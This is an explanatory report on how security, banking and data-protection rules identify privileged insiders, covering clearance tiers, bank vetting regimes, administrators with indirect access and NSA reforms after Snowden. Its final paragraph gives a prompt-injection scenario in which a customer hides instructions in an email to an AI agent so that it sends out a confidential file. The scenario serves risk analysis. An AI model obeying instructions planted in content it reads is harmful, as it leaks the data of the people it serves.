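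Eligibility is a finding about the person, not a test of their role or access. The post determines only whether officials investigate someone and how thoroughly. The finding can outlast the post, because another agency will often accept an earlier clearance instead of investigating again.

The depth of the investigation depends on its tier. The government used to have five tiers, and is replacing them with three under Trusted Workforce 2.0, a reform of its vetting that began in March 2018:

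- The Low Tier is for low-risk, nonsensitive posts, and for passes to enter buildings or log on to systems.
- The Moderate Tier is for noncritical-sensitive posts, access to Confidential or Secret information, and moderate-risk "public trust" posts.
- The High Tier is for critical-sensitive and special-sensitive posts, access to Top Secret information or sensitive compartmented information, and high-risk public trust posts.

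A public trust post is one whose holder could damage the public's trust in government, for example by misusing people's personal records, without necessarily endangering national security. These posts used to have their own tiers, but a comparison table in Interior Business Center's *The Federal Personnel Vetting Investigative Standards* shows that each has been merged with a national security tier. The old Tiers 2 and 3 became the Moderate Tier, and Tiers 4 and 5 became the High Tier.

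The merger makes it easier to move people between jobs, but it also makes a person's tier less informative about their access. The technician will have the same level of investigation as someone in a moderate-risk public trust post who has never seen a Secret document. A list of everyone who has passed a Moderate Tier investigation would therefore show how closely the government had investigated them, but it would be a poor guide to who can reach Secret information.

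The change has been slow. In an earlier report on the reform, GAO (2025) found that the core policies were finished in July 2024 but the move from five tiers to three was still in progress. The reform started with people in sensitive posts, followed by those in public trust posts and then low-risk ones, according to slides from DCPAS, the Defense Department's advisory service on civilian personnel.

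### From periodic checks to continuous vetting

Under the older system, investigators usually did not contact an employee again until her next investigation was due. For sensitive posts without classified access, the regulation still requires a new investigation at least every five years. If the technician had been arrested eight months after passing, and neither she nor her supervisor had reported it, the adjudicators might not have learned of the arrest for more than four years.

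Trusted Workforce 2.0 replaces these periodic reinvestigations with continuous vetting, according to ODNI and OPM's *Transforming Federal Personnel Vetting*. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) oversees clearances, and OPM is the government's personnel office. An agency enrols its people in a computer system that checks records about them and sends an alert when it finds something of concern. Someone must then decide whether the alert affects the person's eligibility.

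The government changed its practice before it updated the regulations. Under a memorandum that ODNI (2021) released in response to a Freedom of Information Act request, people who had been through the old Tier 3 or Tier 5 investigations counted as having met the reinvestigation requirement if they were enrolled in a continuous vetting programme that met interim standards. The memorandum covered civil servants, contractors and military personnel, and even some people in state and local government and private companies. ODNI's *Federal Personnel Vetting Management Standards* (2024) also apply to civilian, military and contractor personnel, so for the vetting itself it matters much less who employs the person.

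The technician's status used to last until its next scheduled review. Under continuous vetting, an alert can prompt a review on any working day. This is an improvement for problems that leave a record, but like the automatic FBI reports proposed for nuclear plants, it doesn't show when someone no longer needs access.

### Insiders and cleared employees

Our technician has now been investigated and found eligible, but under the government's insider-threat rules she isn't yet a "cleared employee". Those rules come from Executive Order 13587, signed by President Obama in October 2011, which required every agency that operates or uses classified computer networks to set up a programme for detecting insider threats. A national policy and minimum standards followed in November 2012. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents* (2011) reproduает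 all three.

The policy defines an insider as "any person with authorized access to any United States Government resource". Resources include personnel, facilities, information, equipment, networks and systems. The definition sets almost no minimum level of access, so it would cover a gardener with a gate pass and would certainly have covered Conyers and Northover.

The duties in the policy and the standards apply to a much smaller group. The policy covers employees with access to classified information, including those who operate classified networks. The standards define a cleared employee as a person "who has been granted access to classified information". The technician joins this group when the agency gives her access, but it does not include an equally eligible colleague who does only unclassified work.

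Cleared employees must have training on insider threats within 30 days of starting work or receiving access, and every year after that. They must also sign an agreement that the agency may monitor their activity on any of its networks, classified or not, and may use what it finds against them in criminal proceedings. The standards don't require any of this for Northover's colleagues at the commissary, although the policy's definition makes them insiders. An agency may go further than the standards.

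In practice, the government mostly uses the narrower term to decide whom to vet or monitor. The broad definition, like CISA's, covers too many people for that purpose, and it doesn't show that the government monitors everyone with a gate pass.

Neither definition depends much on the person's legal relationship to the government. "Employee" in these rules includes members of the armed forces, consultants, contractors and all their subcontractors, and, if the head of an agency so decides, anyone else who acts on the agency's behalf. It expressly excludes only the President and the Vice President, although they presumably have more access than almost anyone it includes.

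A person without a computer account can also count as an insider. NITTF's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024), from the task force that wrote the standards, notes that agencies' programmes must cover classified information in all its forms, including the activities of people with physical access to it. A clerk who looks after a safe of paper files is therefore covered.

The programmes also create new privileged insiders. To spot threats, their staff need access to personnel files, polygraph reports, payroll records, foreign travel reports and logs of what people print. A staff member could learn which colleagues are in debt, and therefore easy to bribe, and what behaviour attracts attention. The standards limit these records to staff who need them and require those staff to have training, but don't require stricter vetting. The regulation on sensitive posts may fill that gap, because handling completed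 background investigations can make a post critical-sensitive.

### What need to know depends on

Need to know is the narrowest of the four limits, and probably the hardest to enforce. It combines the two tests by limiting a person's access to what her role requires. The technician needs to know that a server is full, but she doesn't need to read the reports stored on it. If her account can open them anyway, need to know is only an instruction, and it depends on her obeying it or on someone noticing that she hasn't.

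Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guard member who worked in technical support, had access to classified information and posted some of it online. CBS News reported in *Air Force watchdog finds alleged Pentagon leaker Jack Teixeira's unit "failed" to take action* that, according to the Air Force inspector general, people in his unit had failed to take proper action after at least four security incidents. The inspector general concluded that Teixeira alone was responsible for the leak, but that members of his unit had "enabled" it by not properly supervising his access. His supervisors hadn't known that he was posting the material. The Air National Guard took action against 15 people for dereliction of duty.

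The earlier steps could not have prevented this on their own, because a rating applies to the post and an investigation describes the person only as he was at the time. Once the Guard had given Teixeira access, the main protection left was that someone would notice him looking at things he had no reason to see, and stop him. According to the inspector general, people did see warning signs. The number of incidents, at least four, and the number of people punished suggest that the failure went well beyond one careless supervisor.

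Continuous vetting would probably not have helped much either, since reading a document at work doesn't show up in criminal or credit records. Monitoring what people do on classified networks, which the 2012 standards require, is better suited to the problem. But software can more easily detect that a technician has opened 200 intelligence reports than determine whether he needed to. Judging that would require an accurate record of his duties, or a supervisor who knew them and was willing to ask.

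If technical support staff can do their jobs without opening the reports, it's better to remove their ability to open them, as the Energy Department's rule on redesigning jobs would suggest. Stricter vetting alone might catch some unsuitable people, but the rest could still read whatever their accounts could open.

### The British levels

The United Kingdom gives more weight than the United States to how often a person will have access to the material and whether they will be supervised. Under the British government's guidance on vetting levels, a Security Check is for people who need long-term, frequent and uncontrolled access to SECRET material, and it also allows occasional, supervised access to TOP SECRET material. Frequent and uncontrolled access to TOP SECRET material requires Developed Vetting, which is more intrusive. In the American system, any post that needs eligibility for Top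 Secret information is at least critical-sensitive and requires a High Tier investigation.

Britain's Counter Terrorist Check, a separate level, can apply to people who work close to public figures at particular risk, or who need unescorted access to certain sites that terrorists might attack. Like the American rating for sensitive posts, it can cover someone who never handles a secret document.

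Under the British approach, people who see TOP SECRET material only occasionally don't need the most intrusive level of vetting, just as a visiting repairer with an escort doesn't need to be on a nuclear plant's list. This saves time and spares people questions about their private lives. But it depends on good supervision, which Teixeira's unit failed to provide.

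## Banks: offices held, sensitive duties and access to payment systems

In US lending rules, a bank's "insiders" are people with enough influence to get a loan that the bank ought to refuse. They may have no access to its vaults, records or computers. Other banking rules are closer to the nuclear and defence ones, because they cover people who could steal money, falsify the books or misuse a payment system. Some of these rules identify people by their job, and others by what they handle or can access.

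### Insiders who borrow

The lending rule is Regulation O, which covers banks that belong to the Federal Reserve System, the US central bank. The eCFR, the online edition of the Code of Federal Regulations, publishes it as *Loans to Executive Officers, Directors, and Principal Shareholders of Member Banks* (1994). The rule defines an insider as "an executive officer, director, or principal shareholder". It also includes any company that such a person controls, and any political committee that they control or that will benefit them, so an insider can be an organisation as well as a person.

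A principal shareholder is someone who owns, controls or can vote more than 10 percent of any class of the bank's voting shares. A spouse's shares count as one's own, so if a man owns 6 percent of a class and his wife owns 5 percent, both are insiders, even if neither works at the bank.

An executive officer is anyone who takes part in major policymaking, or has the authority to, whether or not they have a title or a salary. The president, the treasurer and every vice president count unless the board or the bylaws exclude them from policymaking and they do not in fact take part in it. American banks give many employees the title of vice president. A bank with 300 of them could exclude most with one resolution listing who may make policy, without changing anyone's access.

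An insider might use their position to get a loan on terms that no stranger would get. If a director asks for $3 million for a struggling hotel, the loan officer reviewing the figures may worry about her job. Regulation O therefore requires a bank to lend to insiders on substantially the same terms as to comparable outsiders, and with no more than the normal risk. Above a certain amount, a majority of the entire board must approve the loan in advance, and the borrower must take no part in the discussion or vote.

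That amount depends on the bank's capital (strictly, its "unimpaired capital and unimpaired surplus"):

threshold = the smaller of $500,000 and (the larger of $25,000 and 5% of capital)

The threshold applies to the total that the insider and their related interests owe the bank. It is $200,000 for a bank with $4 million of capital, and $500,000 for any bank with $10 million or more. The total amount of lending is also limited. A bank with $40 million of capital can generally lend one insider $6 million, or 15 percent of its capital, plus another $4 million against readily marketable collateral. Its loans to all insiders together can't normally exceed $40 million. This is still fairly generous, since a small group of people could owe the bank as much as its entire capital.

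Regulation O also treats a loan to someone else as a loan to an insider if the insider receives the money, as when a bank lends to a director's cousin who hands the money to the director. But a loan officer who invents a borrower and keeps the money is not an insider unless she also has a role in policymaking. A list of a bank's privileged insiders based on this definition would therefore omit nearly all the people who can move its money.

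### Senior managers and certified staff

The United Kingdom also selects bank staff by job, but its rules cover many more harms than bad loans. Its Senior Managers and Certification Regime has applied to banks since 2016. Mondaq's *The King's Speech* describes the regime as a key part of the response to the financial crisis of 2007–08. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how firms behave, runs it with the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks and insurers.

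National Law Review's *SM&CR Phase 2* (2026) explains that, under the regime, a regulator must approve people in the most senior roles before they start. For staff in other roles that could cause significant harm, the firm itself must certify every year that they are "fit and proper". Basic conduct rules apply to almost everyone.

Certified staff are the closest British equivalent of privileged insiders in the sense used for nuclear sites, because the regime covers jobs based on the harm the holder could do. But that harm comes mostly from bad management, reckless trading or bad advice, so a trader is much more likely to need a certificate than the person who maintains the trading database.

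According to Katten's *FCA And PRA Consult On Phase Two Of SM&CR Reforms* (2026), the regime covers about 139,000 people in about 261,000 functions, an average of nearly two each. In July 2026 the FCA stopped requiring firms to certify one person for several overlapping functions, which National Law Review's *Streamlining Senior Manager Accountability* (2026) says should cut the number of certification roles by about 15 percent. The change shouldn't take anyone out of the regime, because it only removes duplicates.

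That change was part of a first round of reforms that the regulators consulted on in July 2025. Most of these reforms took effect on 24 April 2026, as the FCA's *PS26/6* (2026) confirms. Criminal record checks now stay valid for six months instead of three, and firms no longer need a new one when somebody moves within the firm or its group.

In the second round, on 22 October 2026, the regulators proposed to go much further and abolish certification. Firms would no longer have to identify the roles, assess their holders every year or ask previous employers for regulatory references. The FCA would rely on existing rules under which firms check people's honesty and competence when they start and whenever there is a reason to. The conduct rules would still apply to the people now certified, according to Travers Smith's *FCA SMCR Review* (2026).

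One aim of the reforms is to reduce the number of roles facing enhanced checks, which the Bank of England's *Regulators unveil plans to simplify Senior Manager and Certification Regime* (2026) presents as support for growth. In its 2025 consultation, the UK government argued that annual recertification and the regime's broad scope raise costs and bring limited benefits. Katten reports that the FCA expects firms' annual spending on the whole regime to fall from £434.5 million by about 53 percent, or £230 million. Certification accounts for £133 million of that, or roughly £960 a year for each of the 139,000 people.

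A firm probably learns nothing new from most annual certificates for people who have worked there for years. The list of roles may be more useful than the certificates, but the FCA would let firms drop that too. The PRA would still expect banks to take reasonable steps to ensure that only people "of good repute and integrity" perform the functions that used to need certification. A bank can't do that well unless it keeps track of which functions those were.

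Firms would also be able to appoint some senior managers by notifying the FCA, without its prior approval. A&O Shearman's *The End Of Certification?* (2026) lists the roles affected, which include the chairs of the board's risk, audit, remuneration and nomination committees, and the head of internal audit. Firms would still vet these people, but lawyers have warned that the change could let in unsuitable people, according to Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples*.

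The head of internal audit is the most worrying appointment. Like the official who approves badges at a nuclear plant, she may never touch the asset, but a dishonest one could keep auditors from looking where the wrongdoing is. Notified managers would remain subject to the Duty of Responsibility, which makes senior managers answerable for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent breaches in their area. But Mondaq notes that there have been no cases under this duty, so it looks like a weak substitute for a check at the time of appointment.

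The second round of changes is not yet final. The consultation closes on 22 January 2027, and the regulators hope to make them in the second half of that year, if Parliament passes the necessary bill.

### A ban that applies to every job

Section 19 of the US Federal Deposit Insurance Act restricts people based on their criminal record rather than their job. People convicted of a crime involving dishonesty, breach of trust or money laundering may not work for, own or control an insured bank, or otherwise take part in its affairs. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation can grant exceptions, and Congress has exempted some older and minor offences.

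For employees, the ban combines a contract test with a criminal record test. Its effect on independent contractors is less simple. The ban applies equally to the receptionist and the head of wire transfers, so it sets a minimum for everybody and doesn't single out privileged insiders. It also does nothing about a person who steals for the first time.

### Two weeks away

The Federal Reserve also advises that bank employees in sensitive jobs should periodically be absent from their duties for at least two consecutive weeks, because most frauds and embezzlements require the wrongdoer's continual presence. *Supervisory Guidance on Required Absences from Sensitive Positions* (Schemering, 1996), a letter known as SR 96-37, reminded banks of this in December 1996, after illegal activity had caused some large trading losses.

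Suppose a trader hides a $2 million loss by recording a fictitious deal that appears to offset it. The deal is due to settle in five working days, when no money will arrive, so before then she cancels it and records another. If she is away for ten working days, the fake deal will come due while a colleague is doing her work. But if she had dated it four weeks ahead, it would not come due until after she returned. This is presumably why the guidance also recommends that the absence be long enough for all pending transactions to clear.

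Each bank decides which of its positions are sensitive. Under the current version of the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Required Absences from Sensitive Positions* (2025), banks should consider all employees but look hardest at those with the power to carry out transactions, "signing authority and access to the books and records", and at anyone who can influence or cause such activities. Trading and wire transfer need particular attention, especially where the same people also reconcile the accounts.

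This is therefore a role test, based mostly on authority and access. The quotation joins the three attributes with "and", but it makes more sense to treat each as a separate ground, since someone who can only alter the records could still hide another person's theft. Requiring all three would put most database administrators outside the main focus, because they have access to the records but sign nothing.

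While the employee is away, the bank should cut off her remote access and have someone else process her daily work, and colleagues should not carry out her instructions. Management can make exceptions but should document them and tell the internal auditors. Small banks may rotate people's assignments instead. This is guidance on good practice, but supervisors expect banks to follow it.

Required absence is a good way to expose a fraud that needs constant attention. It is much less effective against a theft that takes a minute, or a program that keeps hiding the losses while its author is away.

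### Fingerprints for people who handle the money

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, takes almost the opposite approach in Rule 17f-2. It covers everyone by default and lets firms make a case for exempting people, rather than asking firms to identify the sensitive jobs. eCFR's *Fingerprinting of securities industry personnel* requires brokers, dealers, stock exchange members, clearing agencies and transfer agents (which keep the records of who owns shares) to fingerprint all their partners, directors, officers and employees. The rule doesn't list banks as such, but many large banks own a broker-dealer that it covers.

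At a broker-dealer, a person is exempt from fingerprinting only if all of these are true:

- she is not engaged in selling securities
- she does not "regularly have access to the keeping, handling or processing of" securities, money or the original books and records relating to them
- she does not directly supervise people who do these things

Transfer agents have a slightly different exemption, and another applies to firms that sell only certain products, such as mutual funds. Even their salespeople can be exempt if they don't regularly handle securities, money or original records. The firm must carry insurance against staff fraud, and the products must ordinarily have no paper certificates. Paper certificates can go missing, so the SEC seems to have worried more about people with physical access to them.

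The fingerprints go to the FBI, which returns any criminal history it finds. Firms use the results to identify people who may be a security risk and to inform decisions about employing them, according to the SEC's *Supporting Statement Rule 17f-2(a)* (OMB.report, 2024). The rule doesn't automatically exclude people with a criminal record, though other laws may bar them.

A firm that exempts people must keep a notice identifying them by department, job or class and describing their duties. It must also describe how it prevents them from accessing securities, money or the original records. This requirement is useful because it links the list of exempt people to the controls that restrict their access. Firms once had to send these notices to the SEC, according to FINRA's *Notice To Members 83-3*, but now they only have to keep them up to date and produce them on request.

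The word "regularly" leaves a gap. A database administrator who works on the original records every day needs fingerprinting, but an engineer who can open the same database in an emergency, and has done so twice in three years, might not, although she could do just as much damage. The word "original" excludes people who see only copies, which is reasonable for preventing theft or false accounting but would be a poor choice for protecting secrets.

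The fingerprinting rule also leaves some doubt about who counts as an employee. FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, fined a firm for failing to fingerprint people who worked for its affiliates. In *FINRA Fines Firms for Fingerprinting Failures*, Barrentine found it unclear how the rule applied to them. In *Firm Settles FINRA Charges for Fingerprinting Failures*, he thought regulators probably read "employees" to include affiliates' staff who handle securities, money or original records. If he is right, regulators are applying an access test to a rule written partly as a contract test.

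### Payment messages and card numbers

Swift, the network that banks use to send each other payment instructions, publishes security controls for its users. Under control 5.3A, a bank should screen staff "operating the user's Swift infrastructure" before they start in that role and periodically afterwards (2025 wording, reproduced in Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) SWIFT Customer Security Controls Framework 2025*, 2026).

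"Operating" could mean sending payments or looking after the machines. The 2022 edition, as copied by the compliance service SECURITM, suggests the second. Its scope is all staff, including agents, consultants and contractors, with "operational (maintenance or administration) access" to Swift-related systems and to the servers and virtual machines that support them. A clerk who only enters payments doesn't clearly fit that definition, but the same text also mentions "operators or administrators", so a cautious bank would screen both payment clerks and administrators.

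Swift recommends repeating staff screening at least every five years. The initial screening covers identity, qualifications, past jobs, legal proceedings, outside business interests and credit, and later rounds repeat only the last three. But the "A" in 5.3A stands for advisory. According to Swift's *Understand Controls*, all users must implement the mandatory controls, while advisory ones are recommended practice that may become mandatory later. The consultancy Elevate Consult counts 26 mandatory and 6 advisory controls in the 2026 edition, and says only one moved from advisory to mandatory, apparently not staff screening. A bank can therefore meet all of Swift's mandatory controls without screening the people who run its connection to the network.

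The payment card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, has a firmer rule for a different asset, the "cardholder data environment". This is roughly the systems that store, process or transmit card data, together with the people and processes around them. Version 4.0.1, as quoted in WithPCI's *12.7.1 Potential personnel who will have access to the CDE are screened*, requires organisations to screen people who will have access to this environment before hiring them, as far as local law allows. Screening is only recommended for staff such as shop cashiers, who handle "one card number at a time" as they serve customers.

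This access test is unusual because it takes account of how much a person can reach at once. An administrator could copy ten million card numbers in an afternoon. A cashier who served 150 customers a day, 220 days a year, and secretly copied every card would have 33,000 numbers by the end of the year. That is still a lot, but she would have to steal them one at a time, and someone might notice that the stolen cards had all passed through one till.

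The wording is weaker on people who change jobs. It covers screening "prior to hire", so a company could hire a cashier without a check and later promote her to run the card database. The PCI Security Standards Council, which publishes the standard, suggests that checks may be appropriate for such transfers too, and that administrative access may warrant more detailed ones. Firms should probably follow this advice, because she could steal far more in the new job than she could as a cashier.

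### One payment and five people

Banks commonly apply a two-person rule to payments, in which a maker enters the payment and a checker approves it. Suppose a bank buys $5 million of bonds. A trader agrees the deal, a payment clerk enters the payment, and an approver checks it against the trader's record and releases it. The approved payment then waits for a minute in the bank's own database until the Swift software collects it. A database administrator maintains that database. The director who chairs the board's audit committee has no account on any of these systems.

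A real bank might not be subject to all of these rules, but suppose this one is, and that its trader and payment staff also work for a broker-dealer it owns. The table shows who would count.

| Person | Regulation O | UK senior manager or certified | Required absence | Fingerprinting | Swift screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director | Yes | Yes, as a senior manager | Probably not | Can be exempt | No |
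| Trader | Only if an executive officer | Probably certified | Yes | Yes | No |
| Payment clerk | No | Probably not | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Approver | Only if an executive officer | Only if the job has wider duties | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Database administrator | No | Probably not | If the bank's assessment picks her out | If she regularly handles original records | Only if she also runs Swift-related systems |

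Section 19 would apply to all five, provided the administrator is on the bank's staff rather than, for example, a cloud provider's. This payment would not bring any of them under PCI DSS, because it involves no card data.

The administrator's row is the most uncertain, yet she may be able to do the most damage. In the minute that the approved payment is waiting, she could replace the seller's account number with an accomplice's. Unless the bank checks the payment again before sending it, $5 million would go to the accomplice, even though the clerk and the approver had both done their jobs honestly. Counting her as a privileged insider might not help much, because fingerprints would show only whether she had a criminal record, and a compulsory two-week holiday would come after the money had gone.

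The trader can get a fraudulent payment past the maker and checker without touching the payment system, because if she invents a deal, the payment will match her record of it. Both the absence guidance and the fingerprinting rule cover her. A two-week absence might help expose the fraud, since she would find it hard to explain away missing bonds while she was gone.

The access-based rules do not cover the director, who could telephone the approver and insist on an urgent payment. Her position is much like that of the IAEA's headquarters manager with the counterfeit delivery order, except that her authority is informal. Regulation O does count her as an insider, but only to control her borrowing.

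A sixth person, who never sees the payment, may set up the accounts of the people who do. If she gave the clerk a second account with the approver's permissions, the system would record the clerk as two people. None of the rules in the table clearly covers her, although New York and EU rules on privileged accounts come closer.

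## Administrators and others who can give themselves access

The person who sets up accounts for a bank's payment staff may not have permission to send payments, but she could quickly give it to herself. She has indirect access, meaning that she can obtain access she does not now hold. A list of people who can currently release a payment or open a file omits her, although she could do as much damage as anyone on it.

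### Ways round a permission list

The simplest way to get around a permission list is to change it. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, lets customers separate the people who manage an encryption key from those who use it. A key administrator can't decrypt anything with the key, but AWS warns that administrators can change the key's policy, so they "can give themselves and others" permissions that the policy does not currently contain. The policy also may not name everyone who can use the key now. As AWS's *Examining the key policy* explains, a policy can give access to the customer's account as a whole, and other permissions within that account then determine who can use the key.

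Other people can use someone else's access. A help-desk worker who resets an analyst's password may be able to log in as the analyst. A developer can add a few lines of code to the analyst's software so that it sends the developer a copy of whatever the analyst opens.

The access needed to make backups is easy to overlook because the work looks routine. On Windows, members of the Backup Operators group can read and write any file, whatever permissions its owner has set, according to a US Defense Department rule in STIG Viewer's *Microsoft Windows 11 Security Technical Implementation Guide* (2026). Microsoft advises giving the backup right only to trusted users, because no one can be sure whether a user is backing up data or stealing it.

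Reading an encrypted backup requires both the backup and its key, so someone who holds one is a risk only if she can get the other. An organisation that checks its backup system and its key system separately might therefore miss a person who can use both.

### A counting procedure

To find all these people, an organisation can start with the asset and work outwards:

1. List everyone who can read or move the asset, including any copies.
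2. Add everyone who can alter or assume the access of someone on the list.
3. Repeat step 2 with the longer list until nobody new joins it.

In symbols, let L₀ be the list from step 1, and let A(L) be the people who can alter or assume the access of anyone in L. Then:

Lₙ₊₁ = Lₙ ∪ A(Lₙ)

The count is complete when Lₙ₊₁ = Lₙ. This always happens eventually, because the list never shrinks and the number of people is finite. At a badly designed company, the final list might include everyone.

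The procedure needs a limit, or it will count anyone who could persuade an analyst to email the file. A sensible limit is to add only people who could get access on their own. This excludes managers whose orders the analysts would obey, so a role test still has to cover them.

Suppose a bank's fraud team keeps customers' account details in a file on one server, and the file's permission list names four analysts. The table shows the procedure from that point.

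| Round | Person | How they could get the file | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Four analysts | The permission list names them | 4 |
| Start | Server administrator | Can read anything on the server | 5 |
| Start | Backup operator | Copies the file every night | 6 |
| 1 | Accounts administrator | Can add herself to the analysts' group | 7 |
| 1 | Help-desk worker | Can reset an analyst's password and log in as her | 8 |
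| 1 | Developer | Can change the analysts' software without a second check | 9 |
| 2 | Technician | Maintains the developer's computer, so could send out an update in his name | 10 |

Only the accounts administrator can alter the technician's access, and she is already on the list, so the count stops at ten.

The risk differs among these ten people. If the help-desk worker resets the analyst's password, the analyst can't log in the next morning and will probably complain. The backup operator can copy the file without doing anything unusual. The count includes everyone who could get the file, but the bank still has to judge how easily each of them could do it unnoticed.

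Some fairly ordinary changes would shorten the list:

- If a second developer has to approve every update, neither the developer nor the technician can change the software alone. The list falls to eight.
- If the analysts log in with physical security keys that the help desk can't replace, the help-desk worker comes off, leaving seven.
- If the server encrypts the file before sending it to the backup system, the backup operator needs no rights on the server and can't read her copy. That leaves six, provided the server administrator keeps the key. A new key manager who could also reach the backups would take the operator's place.
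- If any change to the analysts' accounts or group needs a second person's approval, the accounts administrator comes off, leaving five.

The server administrator is harder to remove from the list, because the server has to decrypt the file for the analysts to use it. The bank may find it easier to check whether all four analysts need the file. If two of them use only monthly totals, the bank can give them those instead and reduce the list to three people.

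The approval rules work only if the two approvers are really separate. If the technician also maintains the second developer's computer, he can send out an update in one developer's name and approve it in the other's. An accounts administrator who can create a second account for herself could do much the same.

### Privileged accounts in New York

Financial companies licensed in New York have to limit accounts with this kind of power. The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Second Amendment to 23 NYCRR 500* (2023) defines a privileged account as a user account or service account (one that a program uses) that can perform "security-relevant functions that ordinary users are not authorized to perform". Its examples include adding, changing or removing other accounts and changing a system's configuration. New York Codes, Rules and Regulations' *Section 500.1* has the same wording.

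This is an access test, and it works well for finding indirect access because it depends on what the account can do. The accounts administrator in the example clearly has a privileged account. The help-desk worker probably does too, since resetting a password changes someone else's account. The server administrator and the technician can change configurations, and the backup operator can bypass restrictions that bind ordinary users. The developer's case is less certain, because his account might only let him submit new code.

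The four analysts on the file's permission list, however, have ordinary accounts, so the definition does not cover them. It does cover most of the people the list leaves out, so the bank needs both the permission list and a list of the people who meet the definition. The regulation deals with the analysts separately, by limiting each user's access to nonpublic information to what the job requires.

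A company must limit the number of privileged accounts, what they can do and when people use them. It must also review everyone's access at least once a year, remove any that is no longer needed, and promptly end the access of people who leave. Larger companies, broadly those with more than 2,000 employees or more than $1 billion in annual revenue, must also monitor privileged activity. The limits on privileged accounts took effect on 1 May 2025, according to Hogan Lovells' *NYDFS*.

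A count of privileged accounts can overstate or understate the number of privileged insiders, because one administrator may have three accounts and five people may share the password to a single account. If a company removes two of the administrator's three accounts, it still has the same number of privileged insiders.

### Privileged access in the EU

The EU's rules deal with shared accounts more directly. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024) supplements the Digital Operational Resilience Act, an EU law on how financial firms manage computer risks. The regulation requires staff of the firm and its suppliers who use the firm's systems to each have a unique identity and a matching account. Firms should limit shared accounts as far as possible and be able to tell who did what.

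Article 21 requires firms to assign "privileged, emergency, and administrator access" only when someone needs to use it or for a particular occasion. Including "emergency" access helps to cover people left out by the American fingerprinting rule, which applies only to those who "regularly" have access. For example, an engineer who opens a database twice in three years still has emergency access.

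But Articles 20 and 21 don't define privileged access, so firms have more room to interpret it than in New York. Banks might differ, for example, on whether it includes the help desk's access. The regulation partly makes up for this by requiring firms to assign responsibility for granting, reviewing and revoking access, which should at least identify the people who control the permission lists. Firms must also prevent combinations of access rights that would let someone get round controls, such as the rights to both approve and send out a software update.

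Firms must update access rights at least every six months for systems that support critical or important functions, and at least once a year for other systems. The regulation also requires firms to withdraw unnecessary access without undue delay, which matters because six months is a long time for an accounts administrator to keep a permission she no longer needs.

### The NSA after Snowden

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor working as a system administrator at the US National Security Agency (NSA), disclosed classified documents. That August the agency's director, Keith Alexander, announced it was cutting its system administrators by about 90 percent. Snowden had been one of about 1,000 system administrators, according to a Reuters story that appears in HITB's *NSA to cut system administrators by 90 percent to limit data access*.

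Alexander said machines could do most of the work, according to Nextgov's *NSA Will Replace Potential Snowdens With Computers* (2013). In *Protecting Against Leakers*, the security expert Bruce Schneier supported the cut but thought it came too late. He argued that the best defence is to need fewer trusted people, partly because the alternatives are expensive. Two-person control, for example, can double personnel costs.

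Schneier is right that removing someone's access is better than watching her use it. But replacing administrators with software reduces the number of privileged insiders by less than it seems to if the people who run the software gain the administrators' access. If one program replaces 900 administrators and 30 engineers can change it, those engineers belong on the list of privileged insiders, even if their job titles don't say "administrator".

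Three years later, the Department of Defense Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016) examined 7 of the agency's 40 security reforms. The report became public after the New York Times sued for it, as Kahn wrote for Lawfare. It found that the NSA "did not know how many users" had privileged access before the reforms. Officials had kept the list by hand in a spreadsheet that they no longer had.

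In July 2013 the agency recorded that it had finished reducing its number of privileged users. An agency official told the auditors that it had "arbitrarily" removed privileged access from some users and made them apply by email to get it back. The agency couldn't show how many people had privileged access before or after this, or how many had lost it. The number then rose steadily as people enrolled again. Some increase was inevitable after an arbitrary cut, but without a starting figure nobody could tell whether the agency ended up with fewer privileged users than it had before Snowden.

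The agency had the same trouble with its data transfer agents, the people allowed to use removable media to move data on or off its systems. Their list was also kept by hand and had become corrupted in the months before the breach. In early 2014 the agency made all the agents reapply, received fewer requests than its unsupported estimate of the old total, and treated the difference as a reduction. The number of agents grew over the following year.

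Motherboard saw some support for the idea that the NSA was hiding how many people had these kinds of access. The Department of Defense Inspector General instead blamed the lack of a strategy and proper records, which seems a sufficient explanation. The Inspector General's report doesn't settle whether Alexander achieved his 90 percent cut in system administrators, because they are only one kind of privileged user and the public version blacks out most of the numbers.

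The NSA made some progress by sorting privileged users into tiers by task and introducing two-person access to some data centres. But the auditors found unlocked server racks at three of the four sites they visited. An electrician allowed into such a room could reach the machines without a password, so a full count of privileged users would have to include people who can enter the room as well as those with accounts.

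### Accounts that no person uses

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that service accounts, digital keys and AI agents now outnumber people many times over, and that organisations govern them less well. A project team might create a service account that can read the customer database, then forget about it when the project ends. The account has no employment contract whose end would prompt someone to remove its access, and no manager would notice that it was no longer in use.

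Definitions differ on whether service accounts count as privileged. New York's definition expressly includes them. The University at Albany's *Privileged Account Standard* assigns privileged accounts only to "a verified individual" and excludes service accounts that applications and automated processes use. A university's list of privileged accounts could therefore be complete under that standard but omit the program with the most access.

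Rules about individuals can leave gaps even where the definition is broad. *Section 500.12* of the New York Codes, Rules and Regulations requires multi-factor authentication, such as a password plus a code from a phone, for "any individual" using a company's systems. That wording doesn't naturally cover a program, which also can't receive a code on a phone of its own. It makes sense to protect programs differently, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends credentials that expire within minutes, permissions for one task at a time, and the same regular reviews that people get.

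The counting procedure needs only a small change to cover an ordinary service account. The bank lists the account and everyone who can use its password or change its program. If software takes over the nightly backup, the bank replaces the backup operator on the list with whoever controls the software.

People with access through an AI agent are harder to count, because the agent can act on text it reads. Suppose the fraud team gives an agent an analyst's permissions and has it answer customers' emails. A customer could hide instructions in an email, and the agent might follow them and send him the file. Anyone who knows the email address could use the agent's access this way, so the list could have to include most of the public.

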